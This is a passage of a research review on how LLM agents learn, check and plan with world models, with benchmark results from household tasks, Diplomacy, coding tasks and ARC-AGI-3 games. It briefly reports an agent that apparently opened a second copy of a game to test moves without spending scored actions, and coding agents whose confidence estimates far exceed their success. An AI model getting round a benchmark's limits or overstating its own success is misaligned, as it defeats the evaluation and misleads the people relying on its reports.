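WorldMind compares an agent's predictions with what happened. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested it in two simulated households with two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1-mini. The agent predicts the result of each action in words. After the action, a language model looks for a direct contradiction between the prediction and a summary of the new state. If it finds one, WorldMind uses another prompt to generate a rule that would have prevented the mistake. For example, if an agent predicts it can put an object down while standing too far away, it gets an error, and the new rule is to walk to the destination first. WorldMind also stores procedures from successful attempts, and it retrieves the two most relevant entries for each task.

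In EB-Habitat, a household-task environment, the number of tasks GPT-3.5-turbo failed because of invalid actions fell from 105 to 67, while timeouts rose from 4 to 30. Ren and colleagues explain that the agent avoided immediate fatal errors and kept exploring. Total failures therefore fell much less than failures from invalid actions.

Ren and colleagues also ran an ablation that controls for more than most studies do. In the other household, EB-ALFRED, every version used the same harness, prompt skeleton, examples and retrieval method. The score gives partial credit for completed subgoals:

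| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No memory, no check | 45.0 |
| Stored transcripts of successes | 36.0 |
| Rules and procedures, no check for contradictions | 33.9 |
| Rules with the check, no procedures | 46.1 |
| Rules, procedures and the check | 58.9 |

Without the check for contradictions, the agent did worse with memory than with no memory. This is good evidence that an agent should not store a rule every time a prediction fails or seems to fail. The size of the gain is less certain. The full system scored about 14 points higher than the first row, which uses WorldMind's prompts with everything switched off, but only about 4 points higher than a plain ReAct agent, which averaged 54.7 on the same three groups of tasks. The ablation reports only progress on the task, so it doesn't show how much the check changed the rate of false predictions or invalid actions.

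### Checked code against step-by-step prediction

Schwoebel and colleagues compared two uses of the same 7-billion-parameter model in their OpenWorld framework. In one, the model wrote each simulated world's rules as a program, which had to pass OpenWorld's acceptance gates. In the other, it received the same rules and predicted every next state itself. The comparison covered three worlds, with eight 20-action scripts per world.

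The programs reproduced all 24 rollouts exactly, while step-by-step prediction reproduced none. Its first error came after 1.4 steps on average in a simulated software project, 2.0 in a clinic's queue and 11.2 in a shared orchard. The model wrote one program per world, and a correct program gets all eight of that world's rollouts right, so the 24 rollouts are not 24 independent tests of code writing.

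Exact rollouts are also weaker evidence of accurate prediction than they seem. Given 10,000 transitions from the software project, a simple method that copies the outcome of the most similar recorded transition also completed all eight rollouts. But it correctly predicted only 30% of the test transitions chosen to exercise every branch of the rules.

Both versions in this comparison were given the rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to infer. This is the comparison's biggest limit. When Schwoebel and colleagues supplied 1,000 recorded transitions and no rules, the program's accuracy on the branch-covering test was 43%, compared with 100% when the model had the rules. A small neural network trained on the same transitions scored 40%. In states with values ten times larger, the program still scored 43%, while the network scored zero. The program generalised better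 than the network, but most of its predictions were still wrong.

The planning scores given earlier come from the software project, where the planner had 12 steps to ship as much work as possible. Each bug lowers the score by one point, and each unit of technical debt (accumulated shortcuts that cause later bugs) lowers it by half a point.

| How the agent chose actions | Steps simulated ahead | Score |
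|---|---|---|
| Planning with the true environment | 3 | 7.5 |
| Planning with the checked program | 3 | 7.5 |
| Simple rule, no world model | None | 5.0 |
| Random actions | None | 3.8 |
| Planning with the language model's predictions | 2 | 0.0 |

Planning with the language model's own predictions did worse than acting at random, but two features of the experiment weaken this result. The language model was so slow that the planner looked two steps ahead instead of three, and Schwoebel and colleagues did not report the program's score at two steps. The software also treated replies it couldn't parse as predictions that nothing would change, and the researchers did not report how many such replies there were.

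Another test in the same study avoids the parsing problem. A neural network trained on 10,000 transitions from the same kind of task predicted 70% of the test transitions correctly, but planning with it scored −2.6. An inaccurate world model can therefore be worse than none even when every prediction can be parsed. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the score, since a cruder statistical model with 75% accuracy scored 5.6.

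### Plans that succeed only in simulation

The clearest measurement of the gap between predicted and real success comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their moves in secret and carry them out at the same time. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict the next board state. The Qwen3 models were fine-tuned on recorded transitions from human games, while the GPT-6 models were only prompted.

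An existing game-playing program, DipNet, controlled the agent and its six opponents. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. It succeeded from 65.0% of 500 starting positions when it played directly in the game engine. Ni and colleagues then had the agent play inside each language model's simulation and replayed its moves in the engine, where the opponents could respond to the real board.

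| World model | Own moves known: simulated / replayed (%) | All moves known: simulated / replayed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8 / 41.2 | 55.8 / 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 / 42.2 | 55.6 / 50.6 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0 / 38.0 | 18.2 / 34.2 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6 / 39.8 | 41.0 / 41.4 |

When the language model had only the agent's moves, every simulation was too optimistic, by 23 to 44 points. When it also had the opponents' moves, the gap shrank to about 5 points for the Qwen3 models and disappeared for GPT-6-Sol. GPT-6-Luna's simulations became too pessimistic because it often produced an impossible board, which counted as a failure.

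The models had trouble mainly with predicting the other players' moves. Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly in 65.1% of cases when given everyone's moves, and in 20.8% when given only the agent's. Similarly, if a second person could press the button in the corridor, a correct rule about the agent's own PRESS would not be enough to predict whether the door would still be open when the agent got there.

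With a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 transitions, giving the agent more candidate moves to choose from raised the predicted gain of the chosen move but not its real gain. The agent increasingly picked moves whose gain the model overestimated.

Ni and colleagues did not test checking predictions during play. The replay used a fixed list of moves, so the agent could not adapt when the real board differed from the predicted one. Some of the difference between 65.0% and roughly 40% therefore comes from acting without feedback. An agent that compared the predicted and real boards after each phase could have abandoned the plan at the first mismatch, though it would still have had to guess its opponents' next moves.

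### Confidence before and after a check

An agent that has tested its hypotheses should be more confident in the ones that passed for good reason and less confident in the others. Evidence from coding agents shows that reviewing work does not reliably have this effect. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, all since superseded, on 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent using the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

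| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident. They were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished code, though the differences could be due to chance. GPT and Claude usually became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

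Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error across all tasks from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer traced what the program would do next, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance; it failed. For GPT, however, the new prompt lowered every estimate by about the same amount. Rescaling the original estimates with a formula reduced the error to 0.01 without any new information about the code. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate, and recommends using it to rank cases unless someone has recalibrated it.

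Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read the code but not run it, so they never compared a prediction with an outcome. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison, measuring a small model's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. On 500 mathematics problems, average confidence in wrong answers was 97% without tools, 91% when the model could run code, and 89% after further training in using code. With web search, confidence in wrong answers to factual questions instead rose from 88% to 90%, and to 95% after training.

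Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the definite feedback from running code, which a replay check would also rely on. But a model that is 91% confident in its wrong answers is still badly overconfident. Access to code also lowered the untrained model's accuracy on those problems from 63.4% to 48.6%, so its calibration over all answers may not have improved. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the final outcome to train an agent's confidence at each step, which again changes the model instead of testing a hypothesis.

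None of these studies isolates the effect of checking a hypothesis against observed transitions. To test this directly, researchers could ask an agent how likely its next predictions are to be correct, run the replay check, ask again, and compare both estimates with its accuracy on new transitions. A second agent would need to see the same log without the check's results, since reading the log alone might change its confidence just as much.

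## Whether checks improve task results, and at what cost

Rodionov's July 2026 study compares four versions of one agent and provides the most direct evidence on whether checks help agents finish more tasks, and at what cost.

### Four versions of one coding agent

The agent that Rodionov built in May combined a program of the game's rules, repeated simplification and a replay check, so its scores couldn't show which part helped. The four July versions add these parts one at a time:

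- **Textual:** the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- **Executable:** it must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and code that plans with it.
- **Simplification:** it also gets regular prompts to simplify the program.
- **Verification:** the program must also follow a fixed format and reproduce every recorded frame, and the agent gets software that checks this.

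All four versions run in Codex with the same game client, a shell and Python, so even the textual agent can write short scripts. Each version played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5 at each of two reasoning settings, for a total of 400 playthroughs.

An agent that could open a second copy of a game could test hypotheses there without using scored actions. One agent appeared to do this in Rodionov's early experiments. In the July study, each agent ran in an isolated container with no general internet access, and nothing in the container named the benchmark or the game.

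The table shows average scores, with the number of unsolved levels (out of 183) in brackets.

| Model and reasoning setting | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
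| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

The verification version scored highest in every setting, beating the simplification version by 0.62 to 8.56 points and the textual version by 2.27 to 13.05. The 0.62-point lead, with GPT-5.4 at extra high, understates the difference, because the verification agent solved 14 more levels than the simplification agent. The score also depends on how few actions each level took, so extra levels finished slowly add little to it.

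Requiring a program did not help by itself. The executable version scored lower than the textual one in three of the four settings, by up to 7.69 points. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator took effort away from playing the game. Adding simplification then raised the score by 3.39 to 8.38 points in three settings but lowered it by 2.94 points in the weakest one, where the agent may not yet have had a stable theory to simplify.

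### How much of the lead comes from the replay check

With one playthrough per game, luck can account for some of these differences. With GPT-5.5 at extra high, the verification agent failed its run on r11l. If it had matched the textual agent on that game, its average would have been 78.21 instead of 74.78. That 3.4-point difference is larger than the verification agent's lead over the simplification agent in two of the four settings.

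The ranking is harder to explain by luck. If the four versions were equally good on these games, a version chosen in advance would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming first in all four settings. So the verification version as a whole probably helps on these games.

But besides the replay check, that version gave the agent fixed interfaces, templates, and programs for reconstructing states, running planners, displaying frames, and diagnosing mismatches. An agent in the executable version had to design these itself or do without them. The ready-made structure might have raised the score even if the agent, which was not required to run the verifier, had never compared a prediction with the log.

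The simplification version is a partial control because it also gives the agent extra turns between levels to revise its program, so extra revision alone doesn't explain the verification version's lead. A researcher could isolate the replay check by giving two agents the same templates and tools and removing only the comparison between predicted and recorded frames from one of them. That agent might still write its own comparison. Rodionov suggests this as one reason the leads were smaller than expected, but did not test it.

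### The price in tokens

Rodionov measures cost in *cost tokens*, which weight each kind of token by its price. An output token counts as 1, a new input token as 1/6, and an input token cached from an earlier request as 1/60. The table gives millions of cost tokens for all 25 games.

| Model and reasoning setting | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 81 | 66 | 127 | 148 |
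| GPT-5.4, extra high | 98 | 104 | 177 | 204 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 63 | 54 | 138 | 205 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 68 | 74 | 163 | 222 |

The verification version used 1.82 to 3.26 times as many cost tokens as the textual version, and 1.16 to 1.49 times as many as the simplification version. Much of the increase over the textual version came from the simplification prompts, which the verification version also includes.

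The textual agent at extra high reasoning effort scored higher and used fewer cost tokens than the agent with the full verification package at high effort. With GPT-5.5, the textual agent scored 72.51 with 68 million cost tokens, while the verification agent scored 65.64 with 205 million. With GPT-5.4, the textual agent scored 40.67 with 98 million, and the verification agent scored 39.16 with 148 million.

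The textual agent with GPT-5.5 at high scored 5 points more than the verification agent with GPT-5.4 at extra high, and it cost less. GPT-5.5 tokens were twice as expensive at list prices, but the agent used less than a third as many. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34.36 in the weakest setting to 72.52 in the strongest. This gain was much larger than the gain from any version within one setting.

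These figures are better for comparing versions than for budgeting. The agents ran on subscriptions, and when Rodionov tried the ordinary paid interface, it cached much less of the input, which raised the cost to about five times the projection. Playthroughs took a median of nearly four and a half hours, and the longest took 53 hours.

### Near the top of the scale

Rodionov later compared the textual and verification versions, running both on GPT-5.6 Sol with an updated harness that included the prompt for agents stuck on a level. "Max" is a higher reasoning setting than "extra high".

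| Version and setting | Score | Unsolved levels | Actions | Cost tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, extra high | 92.34 | 5 | Not comparable | 32.3 |
| Verification, extra high | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.8 |
| Textual, max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.6 |
| Verification, max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.5 |

At max, the textual and verification agents both finished every level. The verification agent took 23% fewer actions and scored 2.8 points more, but it used 3.4 times as many cost tokens. The extra tokens would not be worthwhile if the aim were only to finish the games, since the textual agent already took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. They could be worthwhile where each action is slow or expensive, such as in a laboratory.

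More reasoning did not fully replace the verification package here. The textual agent at max reasoning effort scored three points lower than the verification agent at extra high, though it used a third as many tokens.

The scores are too close to 100 for small differences between them to mean much. The verification agent scored 100 on 23 of the 25 games in each of its two runs, and the two games below 100 were different each time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public, so the model may have seen material about them in training. Rodionov concludes that, on the public games, this model at max did not need a required program, simplification prompts or a replay check to finish efficiently.

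Other changes to the harness may improve scores more than the verifier does. With GPT-5.5 at extra high, the prompt for stuck agents and a faster game client together raised the verification agent's average from 74.78 to 82.01. Rodionov did not test the two changes separately, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

### EvoBelief and its frozen control

For EvoBelief, Wang and colleagues built a control called Frozen WM. It uses the same language model to propose actions and predict their results, but no learned rule can change its predictions or plans. They ran both agents on 134 ALFWorld household tasks and 90 ScienceWorld laboratory tasks. In half the runs, every agent also had a memory that supplied up to four transitions from earlier episodes before each action.

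The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The last column is EvoBelief's lead over Frozen WM in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

| Benchmark, model and memory | ReAct | WorldEvolver | Frozen WM | EvoBelief | Lead over Frozen WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Haiku 4.5, no memory | 33.6 | 35.1 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 23.9 (16.4 to 31.3) |
| ALFWorld, Haiku 4.5, memory | 45.5 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 11.2 (3.0 to 20.2) |
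| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4, no memory | 46.3 | 61.9 | 44.8 | 76.1 | 31.3 (23.1 to 40.3) |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4, memory | 50.0 | 72.4 | 55.2 | 76.9 | 21.6 (13.4 to 29.9) |
| ScienceWorld, Haiku 4.5, no memory | 55.6 | 52.2 | 46.7 | 64.4 | 17.8 (5.6 to 30.0) |
| ScienceWorld, Haiku 4.5, memory | 50.0 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 68.9 | 21.1 (7.8 to 34.4) |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4, no memory | 41.1 | 65.6 | 53.3 | 71.1 | 17.8 (4.4 to 31.1) |
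| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4, memory | 46.7 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 13.3 (3.3 to 23.3) |

EvoBelief completed the most tasks in every row, and its lead over Frozen WM is too large to be chance. But Frozen WM is sometimes a weak baseline, as it did worse than plain ReAct in three of the eight rows.

WorldEvolver is a more demanding comparison because it also learns from failed predictions, but it doesn't apply EvoBelief's validation standard. In the four comparisons where both agents had the memory, EvoBelief led by 4.4 to 9.7 points. Only the largest lead, on ALFWorld with Haiku 4.5, has an interval that excludes zero.

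On ALFWorld, memory raised Frozen WM's success by 10 to 15 points but EvoBelief's by only 1 to 2. An agent can evidently get some of the benefit of the rules from old transitions, without forming or testing a hypothesis.

### Learning rules and validating them

Suppose we compare two agents in the corridor, one with no hypotheses and one that plans only with validated hypotheses. The second agent might do better because it has learned that PRESS opens the door, or because the check stopped it from relying on D. Adding a third agent that plans with every hypothesis as soon as the language model writes it would show how much the check contributed.

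Wang and colleagues did not test an agent that learns rules without validating them. The closest was the MiniGrid version that could act on a rule after one supporting observation, and it did about as well as the full method. They tested nothing similar on ALFWorld or ScienceWorld, so EvoBelief's lead over Frozen WM there is the combined effect of learning and validating rules.

On ALFWorld, validation appears to have had few bad hypotheses to filter out. With Haiku 4.5 and no memory, the agent formed 12 hypotheses and validated 10 rules, although Wang and colleagues caution against reading these counts as successive stages. Most of the gain on ALFWorld may come simply from having correct rules. Across all four ALFWorld runs, rules changed 1,115 decisions, and the next observation fully confirmed the predicted effect in 907. Another 199 were inconclusive, typically because the agent reached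 a closed container, such as a cupboard. The environment rejected the action in the remaining 9.

On ScienceWorld, validated rules rarely guided the agent's actions. With GPT-5.4 and no memory, the agent made 14 decisions using validated rules and spent 424 actions on experiments. The experiments probably explain more of its lead than the rules do.

Two systems already described provide better evidence for filtering. Of 20 tasks, WorldAbduct safely completed two more with its checks than without them. WorldMind did worse than an agent with no memory when it stored rules without checking for contradictions.

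### When the agent had to find a formula

The largest gains were in DiscoveryWorld's Reactor Lab, the source of the reactor tasks described earlier. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while ReAct, WorldEvolver and the benchmark's own agent, Hypothesizer, completed none. The comparison did not include Frozen WM.

Experiments were essential to these results. Wang and colleagues gave one version of the agent a law learned from other reactors and did not let it experiment. It could identify the crystal property that mattered but not the numbers in the formula, and it completed none of ten tasks. Some of the gap between EvoBelief and the other agents may come from its software for fitting equations to the measurements, which helps with arithmetic but doesn't check hypotheses.

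EvoBelief failed all five tasks in which the relevant measurement was radiation with a random background, and it never validated a law in any of them. Its validation standard kept the agent from trusting a law that the noisy data didn't support, but was not enough for the agent to find the right one.

EvoBelief completed 9 of 12 Plant Nutrients tasks at the normal level and 10 of 12 at the harder one, while the best competing agents completed 6 and 9. Those leads are small compared with the variation between runs. When Wang and colleagues reran Hypothesizer on the same normal tasks with a higher limit on output length, it completed 6, down from 8.

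Checking also doesn't have to increase the total number of model calls or actions. Over the 24 Reactor Lab tasks, EvoBelief made 7,732 model calls, compared with 13,057 for WorldEvolver and 38,349 for ReAct. It took 4,763 actions, compared with 7,379 for ReAct. Agents that get stuck keep going until they reach a limit, so finishing a task can save calls and actions. EvoBelief also uses ordinary code for much of its evidence tracking and rule application, whereas Rodionov's agent has to write, simplify and repair a whole simulator.

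### Wrong predictions, better results

All these comparisons leave open whether an agent's results improve because its predictions do. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with training instead of checks. Several recent methods train an agent by rewarding it for predictions close to the actual next observation. Agents often do better after such training, but the improvement could come from the training process itself.

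To separate these explanations, Che and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three different rewards. The first was based on the true next observation, the second on a real observation from a different transition, and the third on a coin flip. In the corridor, the second reward could favor predicting (cell 3, open) after the model goes RIGHT from cell 1, even though that observation followed a different action. Another language model then judged how many predictions were correct on 1,200 transitions outside the training data, and each agent tried every task 64 times.

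The table shows percentages for ALFWorld. In the first three result columns after prediction accuracy, the agent could see a list of allowed actions.

| Reward in training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts | Failed actions | Success per attempt, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| True observation | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 19.4 | 9.0 |
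| Mismatched observation | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 19.5 | 14.3 |

The agent trained on mismatched observations made far worse predictions than the untrained agent but succeeded three times as often. It also had fewer failed actions than the agent trained on true observations. In one task, it reasoned that the microwave would not heat an apple and considered the stove, but then tried the microwave and succeeded.

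A coin flip carries no information about the environment, so the gain from that reward must come from something else. Che and colleagues found that all the trained agents considered alternative actions more often and repeated themselves less. The share of steps spent in loops fell from 24.7% to between 1.9% and 3.3% in the three versions in the table. Random rewards also helped a model that used websites through screenshots, raising the share of tasks it solved within 64 attempts from 34.8% to 39.8%.

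True observations helped somewhat. With the list of actions, they produced the highest success per attempt, 6.9 points above the coin flip. On ScienceWorld, the agent trained on true observations made correct predictions 71.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the agent trained on mismatched ones, but both completed fewer than 2% of attempts. By contrast, in an earlier study of Rubik's cubes that Che and colleagues cite, models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later training.

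The experiment has limited bearing on a replay check. Most of the untrained model's actions failed, so almost any training that made it less repetitive could help. The agents also did not compare their predictions with outcomes while acting. Still, a check could help in a similarly indirect way. An agent that has to state and review a prediction may do better because it considers another action, even if the review never finds an error.

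### The same model in different harnesses

Memory is another possible explanation for gains that people attribute to world models. GPT-5.6 Sol at max has played the public ARC-AGI-3 games in several harnesses, which gives an idea of the scale:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, which discards private reasoning after each action | 13.3 |
| Harness that keeps reasoning and summarises old messages | 38.3 |
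| Codex with written notes, files and Python | 95.97 |
| Codex with the full verification package as well | 98.77 |

The middle two harnesses require no replay check. OpenAI reports that its two changes also cut output tokens by a factor of six, because the model no longer had to work out the game again before every action. A check that triples the token count should be judged against changes like these, which improve results while using fewer tokens.

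The two Codex rows come from Rodionov's study and differ from OpenAI's in tools and prompts as well as memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the 58-point jump between the second and third rows. But most of the improvement came before the verification package added the last 2.8 points.

ARC Prize found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations.

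| Reasoning setting | Score, standard (%) | Score, adapter (%) | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The amount of reasoning strongly affected the score with the standard harness but barely affected it with the adapter. Every adapter run cost less than every standard run. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% still cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

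The December results show the same gap. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in the competition's paper track with a method that gives a model its complete history of observations and actions and lets it search that history with code. A replay check also requires this kind of log, so better memory can make checking easier as well as be an alternative to it.

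### Checks that nobody asked for

Strong models now build some of this machinery themselves. Astra's notes recorded the state of a game in lines such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which give the time, the player's position and what the player is carrying. These notes are precise enough that an observation could contradict them. They did not make up for lost reasoning, however, since Astra also wrote them in the standard harness.

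When ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, where it could execute code, Astra wrote parsers, simulators and planners for individual games. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it observed, much like the checks in this field's purpose-built agents. ARC Prize did not measure how much the program contributed to Astra's play. If a model writes its own check when it needs one, a harness that requires one will add less, which may partly explain why Rodionov's textual agent did so well with GPT-5.6 Sol.

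Reports from the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where teams have to use smaller models without internet access, also suggest that simple harnesses work better. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June with an agent that ran a 27-billion-parameter model and wrote Python as it played. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance, and credited its gains to image input and better base models. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate actions and score them against each other, but its best run had both features switched off.

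The second-placed agent, Reki, kept one very small check based on transitions. If clicking a type of object had never changed anything, Reki stopped clicking objects of that type for the rest of the level. This check takes almost no computation, but it could make the agent miss a button that works only later in the level.

These are the teams' own accounts, without published measurements of each tool, and "hand-made tools" covers much more than replay checks. Tufa Labs later won the final competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Frieder's agent, which does test its hypotheses, reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard with a larger model on a single graphics processor. Frieder attributes the score to many choices in design, training and how the model runs, rather than to any single component.

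The developer of the third-placed entry also warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the competition leaderboard. Rodionov's comparisons all use those public games, so the verification version's lead and the textual version's near-perfect score may not hold on games the models have never seen.
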